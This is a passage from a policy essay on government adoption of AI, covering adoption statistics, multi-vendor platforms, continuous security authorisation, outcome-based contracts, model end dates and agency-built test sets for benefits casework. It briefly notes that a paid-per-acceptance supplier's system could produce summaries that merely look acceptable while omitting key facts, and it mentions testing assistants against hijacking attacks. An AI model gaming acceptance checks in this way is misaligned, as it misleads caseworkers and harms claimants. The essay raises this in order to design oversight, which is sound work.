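In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects will take decades to unfold, however fast the models improve, because people and institutions adapt slowly. On this view, slow adoption by government is normal, and it offers some protection because mistakes come to light while few people depend on the system.

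Businesses are less far ahead of government in adopting AI than the debate suggests. Only 19.5% of American companies were using AI in May 2026, slightly fewer than before, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune. Among establishments with more than 250 employees, the share was 36.1%. These figures count organisations and Gallup's count people, so they aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to call the government uniquely backward. Vaintrob's job-listings figure measures demand for AI specialists rather than use of AI.

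GenAI.mil counts against this view, because it gained more than a million users within months at the Pentagon, a huge and bureaucratic organisation. Simple tools evidently spread as soon as they are allowed. Harder uses have been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Nearly 60% of civilian agencies' AI uses with a known stage of development are still at the pilot stage or earlier.

I think slowness protects people when the government is dealing with its own citizens but can hurt them when it is dealing with an attacker. A claimant is usually safer if the agency takes an extra year to test a system that decides claims, provided that caseworkers keep paying claims meanwhile. Hackers, however, can attack while an agency is still running its tender. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for slower AI development.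 Rivalry with other countries is a serious reason to move quickly on military systems and network defence, but not on automating housing benefit.

### Reforms that aim at both speed and safety

Several proposals would let agencies move faster without giving up checks. The easiest to build is a platform that offers several vendors' models, such as GenAI.mil or USAi. Nguyen sees the quick addition of rival vendors as the government's hedge against depending on one company. If its vendor withdrew a model, the benefits agency could switch to another approved one within days. But the platform would not show whether the new model was an improvement, and the agency's instructions might work badly with it, as one prompt did when researchers moved it from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini.

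Continuous authorisation would replace the single security review before launch with automatic checks for as long as the system runs. This suits AI much better, since the traditional review covers a system as it was on one day, and a major change can mean repeating the review. FedRAMP's new process is a step in this direction. For an AI assistant, the checks would have to include attempts to hijack it with the latest known attacks, but they would not measure whether its summaries are correct.

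Contracts that pay for results are harder to get right. If the benefits agency paid for each summary that a caseworker accepted, the supplier would have a reason to upgrade the model whenever that helped, without a tender. But it would also have a reason to produce summaries that merely look acceptable, and a tired caseworker may well accept a fluent summary that leaves out a date of diagnosis. If the contract paid for each closed case instead, the supplier would gain from quick refusals. The agency would have to check a random sample against the original files and pay less when it found errors, so it would need its own staff and its own measure of quality.

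An end date for each model would deal with the forgotten server. Before that date, the old model and its replacement should both be available for a period, an overlap that users of the Pentagon's GAMECHANGER search engine didn't get. The end date would work best as part of the security authorisation, since a model downloaded for free has no contract. If nobody had retested the model by, say, the second anniversary, the authorisation would lapse and the agency would have to switch the model off. An agency with too few staff might sign the renewal without testing, so the official who grants it should have to attach the test results.

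All of these depend on the agency having its own test, so the reform I would put first is a standing test set. The agency could use it to decide whether to accept a new model, whether a supplier had earned its payment and whether to keep an old model. Suppose the benefits agency picks 300 old files, and two experienced caseworkers spend an hour each on every file to agree on a good summary. That takes 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. Replacing a quarter of the files each year, to keep up with changes in the law, would take another 150 hours. This work would cost very little compared with a federal IT contract, and the agency could use the same files to test every model from every supplier.

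Few agencies seem to have such a test set. This may be partly because the work falls on the caseworkers with the longest queues and has no budget line. OMB could require a test set for every high-impact use, and compliance would be easier to check than with the current instruction to test "where feasible". Agencies with similar work could share their methods and scores through the GSA repository that GAO wants them to use, but not the case files, which contain claimants' medical records.
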